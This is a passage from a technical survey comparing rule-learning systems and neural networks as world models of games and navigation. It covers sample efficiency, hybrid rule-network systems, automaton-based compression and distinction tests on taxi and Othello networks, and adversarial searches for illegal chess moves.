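In Bait, a puzzle game with five levels, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA completed all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps, so its κ was at least 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. DDQN took 250,000 steps to complete two levels and never completed the rest. If we count those 250,000 steps, its κ was 2/5 × 2/250,000, or 0.0000032, which is more than 1,500 times lower.

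EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. Rainbow, a network designed to learn from less data, did no better on average.

EMPA needs few steps because VGDL limits what it has to learn. EMPA assumes that two classes of object always interact in the same way, so a single collision usually reveals the rule for that pair. With ten classes, more than 10^37 game descriptions are possible, but there are only 45 pairs to test, and EMPA deliberately seeks out the collisions it hasn't yet seen. If the player picks up an item such as a key, EMPA tests the player's interactions again, because the item may have changed them.

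The two systems also received different information. EMPA started with a list of objects and their positions, along with information about which object the player controlled and which objects were walls. DDQN received 64-by-64-pixel images. The games were written in VGDL, the same language EMPA uses to express rules, so the true rules of most games were among those EMPA could consider. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work as well in environments that fit its assumptions less closely. They also say they don't intend the networks as a baseline for EMPA.

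EMPA's results also depended on how it explored and planned. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its exploration with random actions, or removed parts of its planner, it still learned rules in the same way but failed to win many games, at rates comparable to DDQN's. DDQN learns no model of how the game changes, so the study compares ways of learning to play more than it compares world models. EfficientZeroV2 is a closer neural counterpart to EMPA because it learns such a model and plans with it. *Reason to Play* (2026) compares EfficientZeroV2, DDQN and EMPA, among other systems, with human players.

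### Rules that replace training data

Rules and networks can also share the work. NeSyS, which Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, combines a small language model with rules written as Python functions. The language model gives each candidate for the next state a probability p. The rules give the candidate a combined score E, which is negative if it breaks them, and the system then picks the candidate with the highest value of

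p̃ = p × exp(γE)

The factor γ is 1 plus the difference between the logarithms of the highest and lowest candidate probabilities. Suppose the language model gives two candidates probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, but the first breaks a rule and has a score of −1. Then γ is about 2.1, and the first candidate's value falls to about 0.09, below the second's 0.25. With this γ, a score of −1 always puts the most probable candidate below every candidate that breaks no rule.

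The rules also determine which training examples the language model needs. Zhao and colleagues kept every transition that no rule covered and only a sample of the others. They tested the trained model with multiple-choice questions about the next state. The table shows two of their three environments: ScienceWorld, a text-based world of simple science tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They kept 45% of the full training set for ScienceWorld and 60% for WebShop.

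| Environment and language model | Network, all data | Network, selected data | Rules alone | Network and rules, selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, Llama 1B | 64.4% | 61.7% | 54.7% | 68.3% |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen 4B | 68.3% | 68.5% | 58.4% | 71.0% |
| WebShop, Llama 1B | 47.5% | 45.9% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen 4B | 47.3% | 46.1% | 90.8% | 92.6% |

Across all three environments, the hybrid used 35% to 60% of the training examples and beat a network trained on all of them in five of six settings. In the table, training on the smaller set lowered the network's accuracy by at most three percentage points, so most of the discarded examples had added little. In WebShop, nearly all of the hybrid's accuracy came from the rules. In ScienceWorld, the network was more accurate than the rules, and the two together were more accurate than either alone.

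The actual saving is smaller than these percentages. A larger language model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the rules from the small model's mistakes on a separate set of questions, and the system kept only rules that improved its score on that set. The percentages don't include those questions or the data used to train GPT-5-mini.

### How much play each system used

Outside these experiments, the amounts of data differ greatly. Code world models used five traces per game. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) used 320,000 transitions to train a language model to simulate the board game Diplomacy, and Othello-GPT learned from millions of games.

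| System | Recorded play | What else it received |
|---|---|---|
| Apperception Engine | one sequence of under 300 bits | assumptions about the form of the rules |
| FAE | one video per game | a rule language for sprites |
| OneLife, from Khan and colleagues | one episode | states as lists of objects, a trained language model |
| Code world models, from Lehrach and colleagues | 5 games | full states, rules in English, a trained language model |
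| PlaySmith | 6 episodes per game | a short description, a trained language model |
| ILP systems, in Flynn's main test | 8 games | full states, predicates, lists of false facts |
| EMPA | under 1,000 steps in many games | objects, the player's identity, the walls |
| DDQN | up to 1 million steps per game | images and rewards |
| NeSyS, in ScienceWorld | about 6,700 transitions | Python rules, a trained language model |
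| Diplomacy simulator | 320,000 transitions | a trained language model |
| Othello-GPT, championship version | about 140,000 games | nothing but moves |
| Othello-GPT, random version | 20 million games | nothing but moves |

Five games of Connect Four contain at most 210 moves, because the board has 42 squares, while twenty million games of Othello contain up to 1.2 billion. The table lists how much data researchers used, which may be far more than the network needed, so we can't conclude that a network needs millions of times as many moves as a rule learner. Where a language model wrote the rules, the table also leaves out that model's own training data.

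The last column matters as much as the middle one because each recorded game gives most of the rule learners far more information than it gives Othello-GPT, which must infer even that there is a board.

In an extreme case, the rule-based system receives the complete rules. In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) wrote the full dynamics of two grid games in temporal logic, which can express what must be true at the next step or at every step. For example, one rule is that a player who moves right and meets no wall will be in the next cell. Their system learns only to recognise the player, walls and other objects in images. It recognised these objects much more accurately than a purely neural world model did, even though the neural model received a reward signal at every frame and their system received only a few labels per episode.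 This shows the benefit of knowing the rules in advance, but not how many games a system needs to learn them.

A fairer experiment could give both learners the same states and the same list of possible facts, then repeat the test with 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 games. A second version could give both only the moves. Most rule learners in the table could not be tested that way, because they need the states as input. The Apperception Engine can invent hidden objects, but its developers left support for a player's actions to later work.

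### One model, four scores

The accuracy figures are as hard to compare as the amounts of data. Suppose a model of Rock Paper Scissors updates the step counter correctly but always leaves both scores unchanged. If the players throw at random, the nine pairs of throws are equally likely. The model correctly predicts the result of the three draws. In the other six, it gets one of three facts wrong, because the winner's score should have gone up by a point.

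| Measure | Result for this model |
|---|---|
| Proposed moves that are legal | 100% |
| Facts about the next state predicted correctly | 78% |
| Next states predicted completely correctly | 33% |
| Next-state task perfectly solved | no |

We can't rank Othello-GPT's 99.99% legal moves, a code world model's 100% transition accuracy and ILASP\*'s 40% of tasks perfectly solved, because they measure different things. A researcher who tests networks would typically report the first kind of figure, and one who tests rule learners might report the last. ILASP\*'s figure also covers 50 games, some with very long rules, while Othello-GPT's covers only Othello.

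Researchers can use a game's specification to compare both kinds of model on the same scale. For any sampled position, a simulator can list the legal moves and compute the result of each. A rule model or a code world model can do the same directly. A network that only predicts moves does not output the next state, so researchers would have to extract it with a probe, and any errors might then come from the probe rather than the network.

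### Do expert games teach the rules better?

The kind of play also affects how much a learner can learn from each game. Flynn tested this on 36 of the games from the 2019 study, using traces from random players and from Sancho, the program that won the 2014 general game playing competition. Each learner received eight traces and had 15 minutes per relation. Metagol's balanced accuracy was 51% in every test. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the other two learners on new games of each kind.

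| Training games | Aleph, random test games | Aleph, Sancho test games | ILASP\*, random test games | ILASP\*, Sancho test games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 66% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Sancho's | 65% | 72% | 71% | 72% |
| Half of each | 67% | 66% | 73% | 73% |

Flynn found no statistically significant difference between the kinds of play. Even for the largest gap, between Aleph's scores of 65% and 72%, the p-value was 0.67. But the test compared two average scores rather than results game by game, so it is weak evidence that the kind of play makes no difference.

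After training on Sancho's games, ILASP\* had perfect scores on ten tasks when tested on Sancho's games, but on only five when tested on random ones. At least five sets of rules therefore made no mistakes in expert play but some in random games.

Experts leave rules untested because they avoid the situations where those rules apply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect, which gives four combinations. Sancho always defects, so its traces show only one of them. In the version Flynn describes, two defectors both score nothing, so the rule "scores never change" would fit every expert game. In Fizz Buzz, Sancho never gives a wrong answer, so a learner can't see what happens after one. Aleph scored perfectly on the next-state task in games like these by memorising the few cases that occurred.

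Random play has different gaps. Random players seldom win before the game reaches its move limit, so Flynn's learners could predict the end of a game with the rule `terminal :- true_step(MAX)`, where MAX is the limit. Flynn left the `terminal` relation out of the experiment because this shortcut ignores that the game also ends when somebody wins. Mixed traces cover more of the rules, and ILASP\* learned the next-state rules of tic-tac-toe much better from them, though its average score rose by only a point or two.

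A rule learner with a fixed time limit can do worse with more games, because extra examples slow down its search for rules. With 16 or 24 traces, ILASP\* ran out of time, and Flynn's software substituted a rule that accepts everything, which has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

### Where networks do better

Networks have the clearest advantage when nobody has described the game as a set of facts. The Apperception Engine needs its input divided into discrete values, and EMPA needs a list of objects. FAE and PlaySmith can start from images, but only because a neural network finds the objects first. That network's mistakes can end up in the rules. When a sprite lay between two grid squares, FAE's network sometimes detected a sprite in each, and the search then learned false conditions. River Raid's fuel tanks took up two squares in some frames and three in others, so FAE never learned how they move.

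Noise causes similar trouble for learners that must fit every example. If one recorded fact is wrong, the correct rules no longer fit the data, and Metagol may return nothing. Of the three systems Flynn tested, only ILASP was designed for noisy data. A network can fit most examples and give little weight to the few that don't match. The Apperception Engine also assumes that the same conditions always have the same result, although learned programs can represent chance, as they do in PoE-World and OneLife.

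A fixed vocabulary also limits rule models. In ScienceWorld, where states are passages of English, the rules in NeSyS were less accurate than its language model. Stella and Loguinov's *QORA* tried to reduce the dependence on specialist knowledge with a rule learner that uses the same kind of object description for every environment and can handle random events. *Object-Oriented Transition Modeling* (2026) found that its method of learning rules often failed to converge in new environments, though it also reports that neural models learn inefficiently and generalise unreliably.

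Networks can also learn patterns that aren't in the rulebook, such as how people tend to play. The Diplomacy simulator predicts the other players' moves as well as the results. Its developers started from 2,000 recorded positions and had the same program choose one player's orders in the simulator and in the real game engine. That player succeeded in 72.5% of the simulated games but only 62.9% of the real ones. The simulator may have applied some rules wrongly, or its simulated opponents may have been too weak, but the success rates alone don't show which.

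## Can a formal specification expose a wrong world model that plays legally?

Yes, although checking one move at a time is often not enough. Vafa and colleagues (2024) used formal specifications to test networks that had learned taxi routes through Manhattan. Almost every turn the networks predicted was legal. But a network often accepted different turns after two routes to the same intersection, even though the destination and the streets ahead were the same. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later looked inside one of these networks and found an accurate map. A failed test is therefore good evidence of unreliable behaviour but weaker evidence of a wrong map.

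### When a model recovers an automaton

Vafa and colleagues assume that the true rules form a DFA. Let T(q) be the set of all move sequences that the rules allow from state q, and let M(s) be the set of all sequences that the network can generate after the moves s. The network recovers the automaton if

M(s) = T(q)

for every state q except the reject state, and for every sequence s that leads to q. The network must never generate an illegal continuation, and it must be able to generate every legal one.

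This standard is demanding. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* cites Gold's 1967 proof that no learner can be sure of meeting both requirements from examples alone, even when the rules form a DFA. A learner could still, in theory, avoid ever generating an illegal move.

If the network allows exactly the legal next moves after every valid sequence, it has recovered the automaton, because it can generate every legal game one move at a time and no illegal ones. But ordinary tests check only the network's most probable move on a sample of games, so a score close to 100% does not mean that the network is close to recovering the automaton.

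### Legal guesses on a very tall board

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. The board has seven columns and n rows, and the players drop discs until it is full, even after four in a row. The only illegal move is a drop into a full column, so the state is just the number of discs in each column.

Suppose a model always gives each column a probability of 1/7. It has no information about the board. With 1,000 rows, a column can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, and only one of these 1,001 heights makes it full. The share of boards with no full column is therefore

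(1000/1001)^7 ≈ 99.3%

On all of those boards, every guess is legal. On a board with six rows, the share is (6/7)^7, about 34%, so a tester would soon notice the illegal guesses. The model's guesses are equally uninformed in both games, and its score is high on the tall board only because the rules rarely forbid anything there.

### Sequences that separate two states

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, shows what a better test should look for. Two move sequences are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. By the theorem, a DFA can describe the game if and only if the sequences fall into a finite number of equivalence groups, and the smallest such DFA has one state for each group. For any two of its states, therefore, at least one continuation is valid from one and invalid from the other. The L\* algorithm uses such continuations to tell states apart, but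 they may be long.

Take two boards with six rows that differ only in column 1, which holds four discs on board A and two on board B.

| Further moves | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | legal, five discs | legal, three discs |
| 1,1 | legal, six discs | legal, four discs |
| 1,1,1 | illegal | legal, five discs |

No test of one or two moves can distinguish these boards. If every other column has room for three more discs, then 342 of the 343 three-move sequences are legal on both boards. The remaining sequence, 1,1,1, is legal on only one of them.

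Vafa and colleagues call the set of sequences that are valid from both states the interior. The boundary, written here as ∂T(q₁, q₂), contains the sequences that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂ and that would be valid from both without their last move. For example, ∂T(B, A) contains 1,1,1 and longer sequences such as 1,3,1,1. It does not contain 1,1,1,3, because the first three moves are already invalid from A. Reversing the order gives an empty boundary, ∂T(A, B), because every sequence that is valid from A is also valid from B.

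The interior can be enormous. In one of the study's examples, the shortest boundary sequence has four moves, but about 8.8 × 10^27 sequences of 29 moves do not separate the two boards.

### Compression and distinction

The tests compare the true boundary with the network's boundary, ∂M(s₁, s₂), which is defined the same way but using the sequences the network accepts. A network gives almost every move some small probability, so the study counts a sequence as accepted only if each move in it has a probability above 1%.

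Compression precision compares what a network accepts after two sequences that lead to the same state, such as 1,2 and 2,1 in cumulative Connect-4. The true boundary is empty, so any difference in what the network accepts is an error. Vafa and colleagues sample 30 complete continuations after the first sequence and check whether the network also accepts them after the second. The pair fails if the network rejects any of them. The score is the average share of pairs that pass.

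The distinction test uses sequences s₁ and s₂ that lead to different states, q₁ and q₂, and gives two scores:

distinction precision = |∂M ∩ (T(q₁) − T(q₂))| / |∂M|

distinction recall = |∂T ∩ (M(s₁) − M(s₂))| / |∂T|

The vertical bars count the sequences in a set, ∩ keeps those in both sets, and the minus sign removes those in the second set. Precision is the share of the network's boundary that truly separates the states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the network also uses to separate them.

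The next table applies these formulas to boards B and A, for four imaginary models that are right about everything else.

| Model | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the discs correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Counts three discs in column 1 of board A | 1 | 0 |
| Counts five discs in column 1 of board A | 0 | 1 |
| Gives every column a probability of 1/7 | undefined | 0 |

The model that counts three discs separates the boards only at the fourth drop. That drop is legal on B and illegal on A, so precision is perfect, but the model misses the difference at the third drop. The model that counts five discs separates the boards at the second drop, which is legal on both. The uniform model treats all sequences alike, so its recall is 0 but its compression precision is 1. A model has to do well on both tests to show that it tracks the state.

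### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a series of turns, written as compass directions. Each state combines the current intersection with the destination, which gives about 21 million states.

The researchers trained networks on three kinds of route: shortest paths between real pickup and drop-off points, shortest paths with simulated traffic, and random walks. The table also shows two ordinary tests. One checks whether the most probable next turn is legal, and the other uses a linear probe to read the current intersection.

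| Training routes | Next turn | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

When the first trained network was given origins and destinations it had not seen together, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, but it passed the compression test for only about one state in ten. The random-walk network could tell different states apart almost perfectly, yet it failed half of the compression tests. Its compression score was 100% when continuations were limited to one turn, so a test of single moves would have missed the problem.

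Vafa and colleagues made the errors visible by drawing the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes. Their algorithm added a false street only when the true streets could not account for a route. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, the researchers drew a second map from correct routes with random errors inserted at the same rate. It looked much more like Manhattan, which suggested to them that the network had learned the wrong streets and that its mistakes were not just occasional random errors.

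### Othello and detours

The study also tested the two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues trained. To measure compression, it looked for boards that two different games reached.

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The championship scores are partly unfair because the test counts any move with a probability below 1% as predicted illegal. A network that imitates experts should give bad but legal moves a low probability, so the scores don't separate ignorance of the rules from knowledge of strategy.

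Detour tests avoid this problem because they check only whether the network's chosen moves are legal. As the network generates a route or a game, the tester sometimes replaces its move with another legal one, and the network must continue from there. The table shows the share of routes or games that stayed valid when the tester chose replacements at random. A valid taxi route also has to reach its destination.

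| Network | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% of moves | 50% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Taxi, shortest paths with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Othello, championship games | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

In a game of 60 moves, a 1% chance of a detour at each move produces at least one detour in about 45% of games. The championship network made an illegal move in 34% of games, so roughly three out of four games with a detour included an illegal move. Its perfect score without detours may mean little, because if a network always plays its most probable move from the opening position, it plays the same game every time.

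The random-walk taxi network also failed more often when detours became very common. When the tester replaced 75% of the network's turns at random, 74% of routes stayed valid. Only 51% stayed valid with adversarial detours, in which the tester picks the legal turn to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

### Are random games better training data?

The kind of play made no clear difference to the rule learners that Flynn tested. The networks here that were trained on random play did much better than the others, but they also had more data. Othello-GPT had more than 100 times as many synthetic games as championship games. The taxi study had 91 million random walks and 2.9 million shortest paths, and used a larger network for the random walks.

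The network trained on taxi routes with simulated traffic is a fairer comparison with the random-walk network. Both have 1.5 billion parameters, but the traffic network made five passes through its data instead of one, so it processed about 8.4 billion tokens against 4.7 billion. It still scored 0.05 on compression. Variety in the routes therefore seems to matter more than their number. Random walks constantly include what happens after a wrong turn, which shortest paths rarely do.

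Results from chess complicate this conclusion. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, networks played black against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Each game began with moves from the network's own training data. The table shows how often the network eventually made an illegal move.

| Training games | Games with an illegal move |
|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95% |
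| 500,000 high-quality | 82% |
| 2 million random | 85% |
| 8 million by the Stockfish chess engine | 15% |
| 10 million random | 67% |
| 16 million by people on Lichess | 11% |

Here the networks trained on good play did better. The paper argues that this is misleading because such a network keeps returning to familiar positions. When the games began with 20 random moves, the Lichess network's failure rate rose from 11% to 24%. With 60 random moves it was 50%, still below the 67% of the network trained on 10 million random games. But part of the difference may come from game length, since a network that plays well can checkmate a random opponent quickly and so has fewer chances to make an illegal move.

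Adversarial detours were no harder for the networks than random moves in this study. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, they led to an illegal move in 52% of games, compared with 67% for random moves. Moves to which the network assigns a low probability do not necessarily lead to errors, and searches that directly target illegal moves find many more errors.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) are more optimistic in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a chess network with 270 million parameters and found that it consistently chose legal moves in situations very different from its training data. This is good evidence that it had not just memorised positions. It does not show whether the network would pass a compression test, which compares two ways of reaching the same position.

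### An accurate map behind a failed test

Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk taxi network, which had scored 0.50 on compression. They averaged its activations over many visits to each intersection to find a direction that represents that intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's location on new rides with at least 90% accuracy.

The network also uses this information. The researchers edited its activations to move the taxi's represented location to a different intersection, one turn from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that leads from the new location to the destination. When they inserted a random intersection instead, it chose that turn in 8% of cases. The network represents streets too. When the researchers supplied an intersection and a turn, the network's response was strongest for the correct next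 intersection on 77% of the streets they tested.

The illegal turns come mostly from errors about the taxi's location. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activation space, so the directions that represent them overlap. If the signal for the true location is weak, the signal for another intersection can favour a turn that is legal there but illegal at the taxi's true location. The risk is greatest after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go. Such states make up 0.1% of states on ordinary rides, but when the researchers recreated the conditions of the map-drawing test, they made up 5.4% of states and accounted for 57% of the failures.

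The same errors affect the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes. They could read the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair, even though 94 pairs failed the test. The network made its errors later, during the continuations. To confirm this, the researchers kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination.

| Distance to the destination, in moves | Median length of continuation | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression precision |
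|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.40 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.17 |

For the farthest destinations, a pair passes only if the network accepts every move in 30 continuations of about 85 moves each, or roughly 2,500 moves in total. A network with a good map will usually fail if it gets its location wrong a few times in a thousand moves. Continually strengthening the signal for the correct location raised compression precision from 0.52 to 0.69. Location errors therefore explain some of the failures, but nearly a third of the pairs still failed.

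This network has still not recovered the automaton by the behavioural definition, because it generates routes along streets that don't exist. Someone who wanted to use it for long trips would be right to reject it. But its developers cannot tell from the score whether to improve the network's map or its location tracking. The map that the 2024 study's algorithm built from the network's routes does not show what the network stores, either.

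For the networks trained on shortest paths, examining the internals gives results consistent with the tests. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% of intersections with 90% accuracy in one of these networks and 17% in the other. The 2024 probes had scored 0.91 and 0.92 on such networks, so the results also depend heavily on the method used to read the location.

### Training for consistency

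Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) used the taxi tests to compare training methods in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. They trained networks on the random walks for six passes instead of one. The ordinary network scored 0.65 on compression, and 85% of its routes stayed valid when random detours replaced 75% of the turns. The team then added a second training goal, which required the network's current activations to predict its activations after the next turn as well as the turn itself. This encourages the network to summarise everything it needs about the past in its current state, as an automaton does. Compression rose to 0.71, and 95% of routes stayed valid with the same detours.

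The two scores do not always rise together. In the same study, a network trained to predict several turns ahead also reached 95% on detours but scored 0.64 on compression, slightly below the ordinary network. A different method of predicting several turns scored 0.32 on compression and 87% on detours. Each test is therefore a poor substitute for the other.

A better training goal has helped less with networks that learn from shortest paths. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict up to eight turns ahead while keeping these predictions close to the activations that the real route produced. Compression precision rose only from 0.11 to 0.14, and distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29 because merging routes that lead to the same future also made it harder to keep different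 states apart.

### What the scores depend on

The most important setting is the threshold that decides which moves a network accepts. Vafa and colleagues tried four values, and the table shows their results for the random-walk network.

| Minimum probability of a move | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
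| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a very low threshold, the network accepts almost everything and begins to resemble the uniform model, with nearly perfect compression and little recall. Vafa and colleagues point out that it does not pass all three tests at any threshold. At 0.01%, however, it comes much closer to passing them all than its headline score of 0.50 suggests. A report of these scores should therefore cover several thresholds. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* criticises the threshold as ad hoc and avoids it by checking only whether the move the network chooses is legal.

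The tests also work without access to a model's probabilities, since they need only questions and answers. Vafa and colleagues gave language models statements about where three people were sitting and asked whether a further statement was possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution but passed the compression test only 21% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

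Sampling, if anything, makes the compression score too high, because it can only miss errors. For the shortest-path network, the score fell from 0.14 with 10 sampled continuations to 0.10 with 30. The recall test for the taxi networks can also miss differences that first appear after five moves, because the true boundary it uses covers only sequences up to that length.

The tests can use a simulator as the specification if it can list the legal moves and detect when two move sequences lead to the same state. Nobody has to write out the whole automaton, so the tests are usable for chess, which has far too many states to write down. Testing only whether the network's chosen move is legal requires even less, and it also works for games that no finite automaton can describe.

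More seriously, these tests detect only mistakes that affect which moves are legal. A model of Rock Paper Scissors that always gave the point to the wrong player could pass all three. A tester could catch this mistake by including the score after each round in the sequence, so that a wrong score would make the sequence invalid. *Chess-World-Model* more directly compares the whole board that a network outputs after every move with the true board. It includes games of random legal moves, which test whether a network trained on human games can follow the rules in unfamiliar positions.

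*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies the idea of compression and distinction to individual neurons, in networks that write out intermediate steps. It measures how many active neurons two inputs share:

compression = neurons active for both / neurons active for either

Inputs that lead to the same state should have a score close to 1. For inputs that lead to different states, the distinction score is 1 minus this overlap. The study concludes that its networks recovered the automaton. But shared neurons are only indirect evidence, because two inputs could activate mostly the same neurons and still lead to different predictions.

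### Testing with a partial specification

Some of these tests can be run without knowing all the rules. A compression test needs only two sequences known to reach the same state. For example, someone who knows that the order of drops doesn't matter in cumulative Connect-4 can compare a network's predictions after 1,2 and 2,1 without knowing how many discs a column can hold. A distinction test requires more knowledge of the game, because the tester must know a continuation that is legal after one sequence and illegal after the other.

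A tester can answer "unknown" when it doesn't know whether a sequence is legal. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) describes a version of L\* that accepts this answer. It treats two sequences as different only if some continuation has a known answer after both and the answers disagree. The next table shows the possible outcomes for a single continuation.

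| Sequence | Is the continuation legal? |
|---|---|
| a | yes |
| b | unknown |
| c | no |

Sequence b is compatible with both a and c, but a and c must lead to different states. A partial specification can therefore prove that two states differ, but compatible answers do not prove that they are the same, so a network may have wrongly merged two states without contradicting the specification.

If nobody can say which outputs are correct, a tester can still check how they should be related. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing programs that learn to act from rewards, defines it with a rule of the form

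r_in(x, y) ⇒ r_out(P(x), P(y))

If a program's inputs x and y are related in a certain way, its outputs P(x) and P(y) must be related in a corresponding way. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the factorial function as an example. A tester who does not know the factorial of 20 can still check that the program's answer for 21 is 21 times its answer for 20.

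Othello has relations of this kind. Reflecting the board along its long diagonal leaves the opening position unchanged, so if we reflect every move in a game, the legal replies must be reflected too. If a network accepts a reply in one game but rejects the reflected reply in the reflected game, it is wrong in at least one of them, and the tester can detect this without knowing the rule for flipping discs. The test does not show which answer is wrong, and a network that makes the same mistake in both games passes. The uniform model of cumulative Connect-4 would pass a similar test with mirrored columns, because it gives every column the same probability.

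## Can a search for illegal moves find errors that ordinary tests miss?

Yes. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity tested a chess network trained on 10 million random games. It chose a legal move 99.86% of the time on ordinary test games, but made an illegal move in 97% of games when a program picked the opponent's moves to provoke mistakes. The opponent's moves are always legal, so anyone can confirm a mistake by replaying the game on an ordinary chess program.

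### Soundness and completeness

Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after the sequence s, and let m(s) be the move that the network chooses. The network is sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s)

for every legal sequence s that leaves at least one legal move. A complete model can also produce every legal move. A chess network that never castles could be sound, but it would not be complete. To recover an automaton in the sense that Vafa and colleagues use, a network needs both properties.

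Soundness depends on how the network turns its probabilities into a move. The same network might be sound when it always plays its most probable move but unsound when it samples moves from those probabilities. Soundness alone doesn't prove that a network has a world model. In Rock Paper Scissors, a network that always throws stone is sound, even if it has no representation of the score or of what beats what. In chess, no single move is always legal, so soundness is much harder to achieve without tracking the position.

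Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can be sure of becoming both sound and complete from examples alone, but soundness by itself is possible in theory. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) imagine an adversary who secretly picks one language, meaning any infinite set of strings, from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one. They proved that a learner can always reach a point after which it produces only new, valid strings, even though it never finds out whether its answers are right.

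They illustrate the difference with evenly spaced whole numbers. Suppose the hidden set contains 4 and 10. The spacing must divide 6, so 16, 22 and 28 belong to the set whatever the spacing is, and the learner can continue this list forever without a mistake. But it may never find out whether the set has a lowest number, because each time it decides it has seen the lowest, the adversary can reveal a lower one. The list may also omit most of the set. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that the definition allows this, which makes it a form of soundness without completeness.

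We can conclude little about any particular chess network from these theorems. They concern an algorithm that checks a list of candidate languages, which is not how anyone trains a network, and they assume infinite languages, whereas chess games of limited length form a finite set. They also put no limit on how many examples the learner may need. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two languages that contain the same strings beginning with *a* but different strings beginning with *b*. An adversary can show any number of strings beginning with *a* and then ask the learner to complete one beginning with *b*. A chess network faces the same difficulty with any rule that rarely comes up in its training games, and that rule rarely comes up in ordinary test games from the same collection either.

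### Steering a game towards an error

In each trial, the network plays Black and always chooses its most probable move. The tester's program plays White. At every turn, it scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. The trial succeeds if the network breaks a rule before the game ends.

The most effective score is the probability of the network's most probable illegal reply:

f(a) = max M(b | s, a), over all illegal replies b

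Here s is the game so far, a is the move White is considering, and M(b | s, a) is the probability the network gives the reply b. A second score is the error of a board probe after White's move. If the network relies on the board that the probe decodes, it should also make illegal moves in positions where the probe's error is high. The third method, the adversarial detours of Vafa and colleagues, picks the move the network gives the lowest probability. For comparison, Balogh and Jelasity tried random legal moves and the legal moves the network gives the highest probability.

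The next table shows how the first score works in an invented position with three legal moves for White.

| White's move | Most probable legal reply | Most probable illegal reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5% |
| B | 40% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 25% |

The program plays B because it has the highest figure in the last column, 30%. The network replies legally, and the game continues. Move C would have produced an illegal reply at once, so even this search can miss an error one move away, and its failure to find an error is only weak evidence that the network makes none. A variant that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies raised the success rate against the network trained on 10 million random games from 97.2% to 99.4%.

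### Twenty-four chess networks

Balogh and Jelasity trained one 86-million-parameter network for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. The datasets were the three random collections and three collections of better play described earlier, with 500,000 to 16 million games each. The first objective was ordinary next-token prediction, with each move split into two tokens, one for each square (e2e4 becomes e2 and e4). The second trained the network to spread its probability evenly over all the legal options, so that it would not confuse bad moves with illegal ones. The other two added a probe to each of the first two objectives and trained the network to predict the board as well.

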